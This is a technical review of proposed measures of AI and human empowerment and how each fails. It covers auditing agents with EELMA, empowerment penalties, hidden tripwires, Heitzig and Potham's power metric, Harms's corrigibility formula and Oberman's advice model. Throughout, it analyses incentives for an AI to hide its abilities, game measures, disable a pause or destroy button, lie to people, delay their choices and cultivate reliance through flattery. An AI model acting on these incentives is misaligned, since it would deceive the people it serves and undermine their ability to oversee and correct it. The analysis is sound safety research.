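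This is promising for monitoring because the method didn't need prior information that logins matter. But the researchers knew they did, and compared actions they had already labelled. An auditor who started from the highest readings in a long record would also need to know how many harmless actions score as high as a login. Song and colleagues add that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions. An agent that persuaded an administrator to log in for it might therefore get a low reading.

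### What an auditor would want to know

EELMA measures what an agent did, so an agent that could log in but never tried, or one that was hiding its abilities, would get a low estimate. An auditor also needs to know what the agent could do, and Wilson and colleagues' distinction between objective and subjective empowerment is useful for this.

Suppose an agent runs on a server with a faulty firewall. It could reach the internet but doesn't know this, so its objective empowerment is higher than its subjective empowerment. It could learn about the fault from one line in a log file, so the auditor should have the firewall repaired rather than rely on the agent's ignorance. Now suppose the auditor gives the agent a control panel that isn't connected to anything. If the agent believes the panel works, its subjective empowerment is higher than its objective empowerment. What it does with the panel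 is harmless, but may reveal what it would do with a real one. An auditor who measured only one of the two quantities would miss one of these situations.

Neither objective nor subjective empowerment is easy to measure. Objective empowerment requires the true probabilities, which researchers have only for small simulated worlds. Subjective empowerment requires the agent's beliefs. In the T-maze, researchers can read these from a table, but a language model contains no such table, and its answers about its abilities may be mistaken or dishonest. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", or what an agent can actually do given its errors and preferences, but they acknowledge having no working definition of it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes looking inside the model for different properties: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates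 and how persistently it pursues goals.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that, in governance, only physical constraints work on agents with zero empowerment, and that agents with maximal empowerment require controls that work through their preferences. The maze doesn't support the second claim. An agent that has looked at the cue has maximal empowerment, but entering an arm still traps it, whatever it prefers. A wall restrains an agent with many options as well as one with few, provided that none of the options gets it past the wall.

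### People in everyday use

No published study appears to have measured people's empowerment in their everyday use of AI systems. The nearest is *Who's in Charge?*, which analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. The researchers mostly rated the potential for this, since a conversation seldom shows what the person did next. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe form, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

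Situational disempowerment isn't an information measure, and it can differ from one in either direction. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them. The study counts these conversations as potentially disempowering, although the users could still have written their own messages, so their channel capacity was unchanged. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values has little channel capacity but isn't situationally disempowered. Estimating effective empowerment would require records of what happened to people after the conversation, but for privacy reasons the researchers could analyse only single transcripts.

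### Do reward-maximising agents seek empowerment?

If capable agents sought influence whatever their task, developers would have a strong reason to limit that influence. Turner and colleagues' theorems support a weaker claim, that keeping options open is optimal for most goals under certain symmetry conditions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) goes further and argues that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment, so it would seek power even without an immediate advantage in reward.

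Their ideal agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A related model, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to its objective that penalises the difference between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, $\zeta$. They then derive

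$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}} = I - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D(\pi_i^*\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}$ is the variational estimate of empowerment, $I$ is the mutual information it estimates, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the differences go to zero, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}$ rises to $I$. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that improving the policy maximises empowerment.

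This derivation improves only the estimate of $I$. Correcting an overconfident decoder raised the estimate for the unreliable switch, but it didn't make the switch more reliable. Similarly, the equation doesn't make the agent choose situations in which $I$ is larger. Suppose an agent receives one point per step in a room with no way out, and nothing anywhere else. An optimal agent enters the room at once. Its self-prediction becomes perfect, and the estimate becomes exact, at zero bits.

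The approximations cause another problem. Hayashi and Takahashi derive the formula by replacing the probability of the actions given the later history with the probability that the optimal policy assigns to each action when the agent takes it. Over one step, this equals the action's probability before anything happened, so $I$ is zero however much the agent controls. Over several steps, $I$ measures how much the agent's actions depend on what it observes along the way, which is the world's influence on the agent, as with the weather diarist.

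They also let the agent choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, whereas AIXI always takes the best one. They acknowledge in an appendix that if the optimal policy is deterministic, the added term can have no effect on the agent's decisions. The paper contains no experiments. It shows that an agent rewarded for empowerment would prefer a region with more control to one with less if the regions' other rewards were equal, but this is true by definition. The argument that other agents would do so still depends on options being useful, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems.

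### Penalising an agent's empowerment

In 2017 the AI researcher David Krueger suggested giving an agent a reward for its task and minimising its empowerment at the same time:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{agent}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope was to steer the agent away from intermediate goals with large effects, such as acquiring resources. Amodei and colleagues had already shown with the million houses and the scribe that empowerment doesn't measure the size of an effect.

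Another problem is that an agent can lower its empowerment by doing something irreversible. Suppose a robot can turn a building's water main on or off at every step, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the penalty for keeping this ability over ten steps is 6.5 bits. If the robot turns the water on in the first step and breaks the handle, the penalty is only 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the robot turns the water off and breaks the handle, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether the building floods. The robot could also lower its penalty by handing the job to an independent machine that it can't recall.

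*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers the opposite approach, rewarding an agent for its empowerment. This would discourage irreversible actions, but it would also give the agent a reason to interfere with other people's irreversible actions. One could instead penalise only a loss of empowerment compared with some baseline, but this would still miss some side effects. For example, a robot that smashed a vase and unlocked a cupboard might have as many options as before. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions another idea, minimising only the irreversible or destructive part of empowerment. This requires a way to separate that part from the rest.

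The size of the penalty also depends on choices that have nothing to do with danger. According to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes actions. If an agent types one of 27 characters at each step, its one-step empowerment is at most about 4.75 bits. If a whole message of 100 characters counts as one action, the limit is about 475 bits, even though the agent can write the same messages. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar problem with the choice of horizon. In the hall with three rooms, that choice would determine whether there was any penalty at all.

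Someone who replied to Krueger pointed out that a general penalty on empowerment would interfere with the task, because an agent needs influence over whatever it is supposed to change. They suggested minimising empowerment over most features of the future but not all. This is sensible, but someone would have to list the features the agent may control. A low score also wouldn't show that people keep their own control. For example, a robot that has broken down in a doorway has no empowerment, but it still stops people from getting through.

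### Penalising information about distant places

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested a narrower penalty as one of many safeguards for an AI with a limited task. It applies to the mutual information between the AI and distant parts of the world, such as an asteroid or a region of the Earth's core. A limited task shouldn't affect these places, so the penalty leaves the AI free to influence what it is working on. It would apply if the AI mined asteroids or took the Earth apart for metal.

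The argument for it is that if the AI has changed the asteroid, anyone with perfect knowledge of the AI could easily work out the asteroid's state. But mutual information measures how much that knowledge *adds*. Suppose the asteroid stays as it is unless the AI mines it, which it will do with probability $p$. The mutual information is then the entropy of that decision:

| Probability that the AI mines the asteroid | Mutual information |
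|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 |

An AI that is certain to mine the asteroid receives no penalty, because an observer who knows its policy already expects the mining and learns nothing more from the AI's state. The penalty is highest for an AI that might or might not mine it, and the AI could reduce the penalty by committing itself to mining.

Using channel capacity would avoid this, because capacity measures what the AI could do. An AI able to mine the asteroid would score at least 1 bit even if it never did so, which would discourage it from acquiring a rocket. But an AI that already had the rocket would face no extra penalty for using it.

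Penalising ordinary mutual information also penalises knowledge. An AI that photographs the asteroid through a telescope shares information with it without moving it. Delayed effects can also escape the penalty, since a probe on its way to the asteroid has not yet changed anything there. Many dangerous actions are also local. An AI could take over a city's electricity supply without any measurable effect on the Earth's core.

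Kulveit also proposed hidden tripwires, which are distant objects that the AI loses a lot of reward for changing. The AI doesn't know which objects these are, so it has to be careful everywhere. Because the penalty applies to the change itself, certainty about mining would no longer let the AI avoid it, but the tripwires must stay secret from a system that may be good at discovering things.

### Reading a gauge and training against it

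Most of these failures matter much more in training than in measurement. The small models on the retail help desk were not optimising for empowerment, and Song and colleagues could explain the high readings by examining what the models had done. If developers rewarded an agent for a high reading, training would reinforce varied invalid commands wherever these were easier to produce than useful work. If developers penalised high readings, training would reinforce behaviour that the estimator underrates. That behaviour might have less influence, or it might exert influence through events missing from the text record. The over-optimisation argument therefore also applies to measures of the agent's own influence.

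Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely, and they recommend using it alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks. In an appendix, however, they call training agents on their estimate of empowerment a promising direction for future work.

Keeping the estimate out of the reward doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers also use it to select models. Suppose a test based on the estimate mistakenly passes 5% of dangerous models. That error rate may be acceptable for checking one model. But if a developer's method keeps producing dangerous models, and the developer changes and retests each one that fails, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 passes, assuming the errors are independent.

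## Goal-based measures of human power proposed as replacements

Channel capacity gives a reversed heating switch the same score as a working one because it doesn't depend on what people are trying to achieve. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure power as the ability to attain goals. Their measures cover many goals a person might have, so an assistant still doesn't need to know which one the person actually has. These measures avoid some of the failures of empowerment but are not necessarily safe to maximise.

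### Ngo's counterfactual definition

Richard Ngo's suggestion in the online discussion of corrigibility began with hoarding. He expected that an AI maximising people's POWER would never let them spend it, yet somebody who can never spend their power doesn't really have any. He proposed defining a person's power as how well they would do, on average, if their goal had come from some distribution $\mathcal{G}$ of possible goals. Ngo gave the definition in words. In symbols it is roughly

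$$\text{Power}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{G}}\big[V_g(\pi\mid \text{do}(\text{goal}=g))\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's way of behaving, $V_g$ is how fully the person achieves $g$, and "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting something from outside.

Suppose a woman can put up one of eight buildings. If the AI always persuades her to wait, she never gets the building she wants, whichever it is, so her power is zero. If it helps her to build whatever she chooses, her power is at its maximum. Using up her options doesn't reduce her power, because the definition measures how things turn out, not how many options she has at each moment. An AI maximising this quantity would have to balance letting people pursue their goals against preventing self-destructive actions. The balance depends on $\mathcal{G}$, but Ngo hoped that it wouldn't be very sensitive to the details, especially if the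 AI didn't maximise fully.

Another advantage of the definition is that Ngo's AI would choose its behaviour by how well that behaviour would serve every goal in $\mathcal{G}$, so no amount of evidence about the person's real goal would make it ignore the others. An AI that tries to learn what someone wants, by contrast, has less reason to listen to them once it is confident that it knows.

Ngo himself worried that these counterfactuals are not clearly defined. For example, a world where people valued paperclips instead of love makes no sense to anyone who knows a little about evolution, so there may be no sensible answer to what the AI would do in it. The AI might realise that it was in a strange hypothetical and behave accordingly. If we instead treat the change of goal as an outside intervention, the best policy is something like waiting until the person's goal suddenly and inexplicably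 changes, and then optimising hard for the new one. An AI with this policy would do well on the measure but might do nothing useful in practice, because real goals don't change like that.

Ngo answered his own worry by arguing that seeing somebody as an agent already involves imagining them with other goals. This argument works for ordinary alternatives, such as wanting a workshop instead of a greenhouse. It works less well for goals like wanting paperclips, so somebody has to decide which alternatives are ordinary enough to count.

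A commenter added that a superintelligent AI might talk people into valuing only power. Whether Ngo's definition penalises this depends on when we set the goal. If we set it before the conversation, persuading the woman to give up her greenhouse lowers the score. If we set it afterwards, we overwrite the effect of the persuasion, so the score doesn't change.

### From goals to individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a much more detailed measure of this type. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised it and derived most of its form from axioms. Their assistant has a model of the world and a model of how each person would behave if they had a given goal, but it forms no beliefs about which goal each person actually has.

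A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world that the person would like to reach. Goal attainment from state $s$ is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$, which is less than 1, discounts later success. If the world ends without satisfying the goal, $C_g$ is zero. So $C_g$ is the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a deduction for delay. The expectation uses the person's predicted behaviour, including their mistakes. A burglar who doesn't know the code to a safe therefore gets almost no credit for being able to type it.

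Individual power combines these numbers over all the goals on a list:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The parameter $\zeta$ (zeta) sets how much the measure favours reliability. Suppose one drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee, and always works. A second machine has one button that gives tea or coffee at random, and another that gives milk or juice at random. Each machine gives 1 bit of empowerment, because one can always tell from the drink which button the person pressed. With $\zeta=2$ and no deduction for delay, the first machine gives $\log_2(1^2+1^2)=1$ bit of individual power. The second gives $\log_2(4\times 0.5^2)=0$ bits, because there are four drinks the person could have as a goal, and they can get the one they want only half the time.

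The same formula gives sensible results for several cases that cause trouble for empowerment:

| Situation | Empowerment | Individual power ($\zeta=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, both certain | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four outcomes; the chosen one comes 70% of the time, otherwise one of the four at random | 0.87 bits | 1.26 bits |
| Heating switch that works 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
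| Heating that comes on at random | 0 | −1 bit |
| Reversed heating switch, occupant unaware | 1 bit | Lowest possible, since the occupant attains neither goal |

(These figures leave out any goal that the present state already satisfies. The 2026 version requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero.)

One axiom requires power to rise when attainment moves from a harder goal to an easier one, which forces $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. Another requires power to add up across two parts of life that don't affect each other, which produces the logarithm. The case for setting $\zeta$ to exactly 2 is weaker. Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, and Heitzig and Potham find it natural that someone whose $k$ goals come about purely by chance should have $-\log_2 k$. Only $\zeta=2$ gives that symmetry, which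 is elegant but is no evidence of how much people value reliability.

The preference for reliability can lead an assistant to remove options that people want. Suppose a teacher could give somebody a 50% chance of becoming a nurse if they wanted to be one, or a 50% chance of becoming a pianist if they wanted that instead. The sum is $0.25+0.25=0.5$. If the teacher dropped piano lessons and made success in nursing certain, the sum would be 1. Average attainment across the two goals is the same, but an assistant maximising individual power would drop piano lessons, and somebody who wanted to be a pianist would have no chance.

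The result also depends on the list of goals. In the toggle board example, if the only goals are to enter the four rooms, the doors give up to 2 bits and the toggles contribute nothing. Heitzig and Potham worry that people could misspecify or manipulate such a list, and they suggest making every possible state a goal instead. But the useless board can reach many more states than the doors, so the assistant would again choose the toggles if we ignore delay.

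### People, time and uncertainty

The next formula combines the power of everyone the assistant affects:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

Here $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the measure protects people with little power. Suppose Ann and Ben have 1 bit each and $\xi=1$. The sum is $0.5+0.5=1$, so $P$ is zero. If the assistant takes away Ann's last choice, her term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and $P$ is negative however much power Ben gains.

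This protects bystanders better than adding up empowerment does. If closing a passage gives the user 1.5 bits and takes 1.4 from the bystander, the total rises. But if both started with 2 bits, $P$ falls from 1 to 0.42, so the assistant would leave the passage open.

The protection weakens in a larger group. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking Ann's last choice and giving the other two 3 bits each reduces the sum to 1.25, so the assistant would do it. The theorem in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires $\xi$ to be at least $\log_2(k+1)$ to protect one person's last bit against gains by $k$ others who also have 1 bit. For a million people, that is about 20, and the score then depends almost entirely on the person with the fewest bits.

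Adding a person also lowers $P$, unless that person has unlimited power. One person with 2 bits gives $P=2$, but two people with 2 bits each give $P=1$. The formulas assume a fixed population, so this matters only if the designer lets the population vary. The assistant would then have a reason to discourage births, as in Jacob Cannell's scenario. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics will arise.

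Long-term power then combines all future moments and all the ways that events could turn out:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\bigg[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\bigg].$$

The discount factor $\gamma_r$ sets the weight the assistant gives to later power. A larger $\eta$ gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a larger $\rho$ makes the assistant more averse to uncertainty. With $\rho=1$, the assistant can calculate $L$ one step at a time, working backwards in time.

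### Why the assistant doesn't maximise fully

The assistant chooses actions by soft maximisation:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term power that it expects after action $a$. If $\beta_r$ is zero, it acts at random. As $\beta_r$ grows, it becomes more likely to take the best action. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite because the world model may be wrong, and because the measure will almost certainly miss subtle parts of power that full maximisation could drive to very bad values. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on incomplete objectives for this concern.

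Soft maximisation helps only if the errors are small. In the earlier example, one plan in 100,000 scores 30 bits while giving the person no control, and no other plan scores more than 10. With $\beta_r=1$, the bad plan is at least a million times as likely as any other plan, so an assistant comparing 100,000 plans would choose it at least 91% of the time. With $\beta_r=0.5$, that chance could be as low as 1%. But a plan scoring 10 bits would then be only 32 times as likely as one scoring zero, so if good plans were rare, the assistant would mostly choose poor ones.

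### What the assistant would do

Heitzig and Potham derive the assistant's behaviour in several small models. In the first, it decides how many options to offer somebody who makes mistakes. If $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks the right option, the best number is

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

An assistant maximising empowerment would keep adding options. This assistant stops when further options would cause too many mistakes, but it may stop late. With $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$, it offers 19 options, although the person would pick the right one only 53% of the time. A menu of five would raise that to 83%, but it scores 1.8 bits, compared with 2.4 for the menu of 19. Whenever $\zeta=2$ and the person is reasonably careful, the highest-scoring menu gives them only about an even chance of getting what they want.

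Another model concerns confirmation. A person gives one of two orders and makes a mistake 10% of the time. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the assistant asks them to confirm once before it acts. This reduces the chance of eventually carrying out the wrong order from 10% to 1.2%, and further questions would cost more in delay than they saved in mistakes. (The 2025 version says that the assistant asks twice, but the 2026 formula gives once.)

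The assistant also makes binding commitments when it can. A person who knows what a button will do can plan better, so labelling the buttons increases that person's power. Committing to the policy the assistant would have followed anyway is provably at least as good as staying silent, assuming a perfectly rational person and a fully maximising assistant. In the 2025 version, the assistant predicts behaviour as if people expected the worst action the assistant had not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic.

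In the last model, the assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, because the button gives the person another choice and a pause does only temporary harm. It usually disables the destroy button, because if the person pressed it, they would lose the assistant's help for good.

How often people may press the pause button before the assistant disables it depends on how useful the assistant is. For an assistant that raises someone's power from 90 to 100 bits, Heitzig and Potham report that it tolerates pauses in fewer than about one step in 11. Their proof appears to contain a slip, however. It uses $y^{-\xi\eta}$ for a person with $y$ bits, whereas the definitions above give $2^{-\xi\eta y}$. With the definitions and $\xi\eta=1$, the assistant leaves the pause button on only if

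$$\gamma_r\,p\,(2^{d}-1)<1,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a pause at each step and $d$ is the number of bits that the assistant adds. For 10 bits, $p$ must be below about one in 1,000. The general conclusion survives, but the assistant becomes less willing to accept a pause as it becomes more useful. The same correction makes it less willing to leave the destroy button working. Few people would call an AI corrigible if it decided for itself whether its off switch worked.

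### Delay instead of hoarding

An assistant maximising these formulas wouldn't permanently stop the woman from building, because that would put all eight of her goals out of reach and her individual power would collapse. But it would have a reason to make her wait, because the formulas measure power again at every step.

Suppose the assistant can decide when her building is finished. There are ten steps, $\zeta=2$, $\gamma_h=0.99$, $\gamma_r=0.9$, and $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are all 1. While the plot is empty and a building is on its way, she has almost 3 bits. Once the building stands, she has none, because she has attained one goal and can't attain the others. If the building is ready by the second step, $L$ is −2.5 bits. If it is ready only at the tenth, $L$ is −0.3 bits, so the longest delay scores highest. With the $\beta_r$ of 5 that Heitzig and Potham used in their simulation, the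 assistant would be about 1,900 times as likely to choose the long delay as the early finish.

A designer can prevent this by penalising delay more heavily. With $\gamma_h=0.5$, finishing at once scores best, but the assistant would then also neglect any goal that takes people a long time to reach, such as a degree.

Heitzig and Potham accept that delaying an irreversible action lets the person keep the power to decide for longer, and they say the assistant will eventually obey. Their result about asking once for confirmation leaves out this motive to delay, because it sets $\gamma_r$ to zero, so only present power counts toward the assistant's reward. Ngo's definition avoids the motive by scoring the whole course of events once, but it also gives the assistant less reason to keep options open for goals the woman might adopt later.

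### The simulated door

The only experiment is in the 2025 paper. A simulated person in a small grid wants to reach a cell behind a locked door but can't open the door. The assistant doesn't know the person's goal, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. It first learns how the person would pursue each goal, then learns its own behaviour by trial and error, with $\zeta=2$, $\xi=1$, $\eta=1.1$ and both discount factors at 0.99.

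In all five training runs, the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that an assistant can learn from the measure in a small world. But helpers trained on simpler measures have also opened doors and cleared paths, and Heitzig and Potham did not compare their measure with any of them. The world contained no one but the person being helped, who could take back every choice, so the experiment didn't test the situations where the measures should differ most. The 2026 paper is entirely theoretical and leaves further tests to a later paper.

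### Troubling incentives

Heitzig and Potham list several incentives that people may not like. The assistant might gain more power than it gives away, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might refuse to let people pause or destroy it. It might also move power from some people or periods to others. It would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they probably wouldn't use them.

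An assistant maximising the measure might also deceive people about each other. Suppose two villages share a fishing ground, and each would overfish if it expected the other to. The assistant could falsely tell each village that the other had agreed to hold back. If both believed it, the fish would survive and people in both villages could attain more of their goals, so the lie would raise the measure. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts. This could discourage such lies, but not lies about other things.

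They argue that these effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But the effects occur when they increase *measured* power, and the measure may be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper they recognise this, calling for independent attempts to break the whole approach and warning that a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking".

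The 2026 paper also considers a compromise in which the assistant learns about people's actual goals and gives more weight to the goals they are more likely to have. This would reduce the influence of irrelevant goals, but the assistant could be wrong about what people want, which is the problem the measure was meant to avoid.

### Harms's formula and its minus sign

Max Harms published a formal measure of corrigibility in 2024, before he and Ram Potham proposed corrigibility as an overriding objective. The measure is based on the power of the principal, the person the AI should serve. Roughly, a principal has power if acting on their values leads to better results, by those values, than acting on somebody else's would.

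Let $v$ and $v'$ be two sets of values that come independently from a fixed distribution $Q$. The principal's own values are $v'$. Harms compared two cases:

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}[v(d)]-\mathbb{E}[v(d')].$$

The outcome is $d$ when the principal acts as someone with values $v$ would, and $d'$ when they act on their own values $v'$. Both terms measure how good the outcome is according to $v$. Harms subtracted the term for $d'$ so that a principal whose actions make no difference would have zero power.

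The following year, he announced that the formula "incentivizes the agent to ruin the universe". To show why, he supposed that actions fully reveal the values behind them, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. The AI then chooses a rule $f$, whose inputs are the principal's real values and the values that their action reveals:

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\big].$$

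An AI can raise the score by obeying when the two inputs to $f$ differ and causing a disaster when they agree. The inputs always agree in the second term and usually differ in the first, so the disaster makes the subtracted term very negative. If $v$ and $v'$ happen to be the same, the two terms are equal and cancel, so the disaster doesn't lower the score. Harms had expected the best rule to be obedience, meaning that the AI does whatever the action indicates. He thought that the AI couldn't do much to make the result bad for $v$ in the second term, where it sees only $v'$. He had overlooked that $f$ can depend on whether its inputs agree, and that the AI can choose something that is bad for almost everyone.

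Suppose the principal is equally likely to want a room warm or cool. They value the right temperature at 1, the wrong one at 0 and a burnt-down house at −10. The two rules score as follows:

| AI's rule | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do what the action asks for | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obey if action and values differ, otherwise burn the house down | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

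Real people mostly act on their own values, so in practice the two inputs agree, and the second rule burns the house down.

The obvious repair is to drop the subtracted term. Obedience then scores 1 and arson −4.5. Harms still saw a problem, because if the principal's words were unclear, the AI might serve whatever values were most typical, or gather power until the meaning became clear. The repaired formula also gives very little weight to the ordinary case, in which the real and revealed values match. With a million equally likely sets of values, that would happen once in a million draws, so burning the house down whenever they matched would lower the average score by only about 0.00001. Harms also considered a more complicated repair, but decided to discard the formula and keep it only as a cautionary tale.

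Harms's full measure of corrigibility also penalised the AI for making the principal's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms pointed out that the penalty would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. A commenter added that it would stop the AI from defending the principal against manipulation by others, and Harms agreed that this part of the measure was inadequate too.

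Heitzig and Potham's formulas subtract no such term, so the flaw doesn't show that every goal-based measure is dangerous. But few people had checked Harms's mathematics, and he found the error only while working through a toy problem that another researcher had asked about. The probable slip in the proof about the pause button is a smaller example of how hard such errors are to catch.

### Control lost through advice

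*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies how people can lose control to an AI that only gives advice, even though they can ignore it. For example, someone might at first check an assistant's driving directions, stop because they are usually right, and after a year be unable to find the way alone.

Oberman asks four things of a measure of power in this setting:

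- It should not depend on a distribution over possible goals.
- It should measure the ability to change outcomes, and not how good the outcomes already are.
- It should be zero for an AI whose messages have no effect, and should equal the power of an AI acting directly if people always obey.
- It should allow us to subtract what someone can still attain from what they could attain at the start.

POWER fails the first two criteria because it needs a distribution of goals and is high for somebody who receives large rewards whatever they do. Empowerment fails the last because we can't infer from a loss of 3 bits how much less a person can attain of what they care about.

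Oberman's alternative is the result that a person can guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of their behaviour that follows the AI's advice. For a utility function $u$ and a state $x$, the guaranteed value is

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

The person chooses the best plan $\pi$ for when they don't follow the advice, and the AI sends the messages $\sigma$ that are worst for them. A person's power is the collection of the resulting values, one for each possible $u$. Comparing these collections doesn't require a distribution of goals, but turning a collection into a single number requires a utility function. Oberman uses the one the person has at the start.

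If the AI can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, a higher $\varepsilon$ never raises any of the guaranteed values. This is true even if the AI is kind. If it always recommends what the person would have chosen, they lose nothing in practice, but they could not fully resist if the advice changed.

The main result concerns an AI that people reward with approval. It can just answer, or it can also cultivate reliance, for instance through flattery. Cultivating reliance lowers approval now, but people who rely on the AI approve of it more later. In Oberman's example, one round of cultivation lowers approval by 0.1 and raises $\varepsilon$ from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first such message adds a discounted total of 0.097 to later approval in a 15-round conversation, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and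 0.102 in a 16-round conversation. Under the best policy, the AI therefore cultivates reliance in a 16-round conversation but never in a 15-round one. In a relationship without end, it does so for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour follows the advice.

A check at launch can't rule this out, because the AI's messages later change the quantity the check measured. A permanent outside cap on $\varepsilon$ limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose. Wiping the AI's influence often enough removes its reason to cultivate. Neither reverses the effects of advice people have already followed.

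These are theorems about a simple model, with no data from real users. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, changes in what people want, and skills lost through lack of practice. Oberman doesn't propose the guarantee as an objective for an AI. In any given state of the world, the guarantee is highest when the person ignores the AI, so an adviser that maximised it would have a reason to get people to ignore even good advice.

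### Which failures remain

| Proposal | Failures it removes | Failures it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's counterfactual power | Hoarding; credit for outcomes nobody wants, if the list of goals is good | Counterfactuals without a clear meaning; no protection for bystanders |
| Heitzig and Potham's long-term power | Refusing to let people ever use their options; credit for swapped outcomes and unusable options; neglect of bystanders | A reason to delay final choices; dependence on the list of goals; rewards for some lies; resistance to shutdown |
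| Harms's original formula | Indifference to what people value | A reward for disaster |
| Harms's formula without the subtracted term | The reward for disaster | Little weight on the case where people act on their own values |
| Oberman's guarantee | Dependence on a distribution of goals; blindness to growing reliance | Blindness to changes in what people want; unsuitable as an objective |

None of the repairs removes the danger of over-optimisation. Heitzig and Potham's measure relies on a model of what people would manage to do, and errors in that model can be as large as the errors in channel capacity. Suppose an assistant offers somebody a control panel with a thousand settings, each achieving a different goal. If the assistant thinks the person would find the right setting 90% of the time, it credits them with 9.7 bits. If they would actually find it only 1% of the time, the correct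 score is −3.3 bits. An assistant that searched widely for high scores would tend to find the plans where it overestimated people most.
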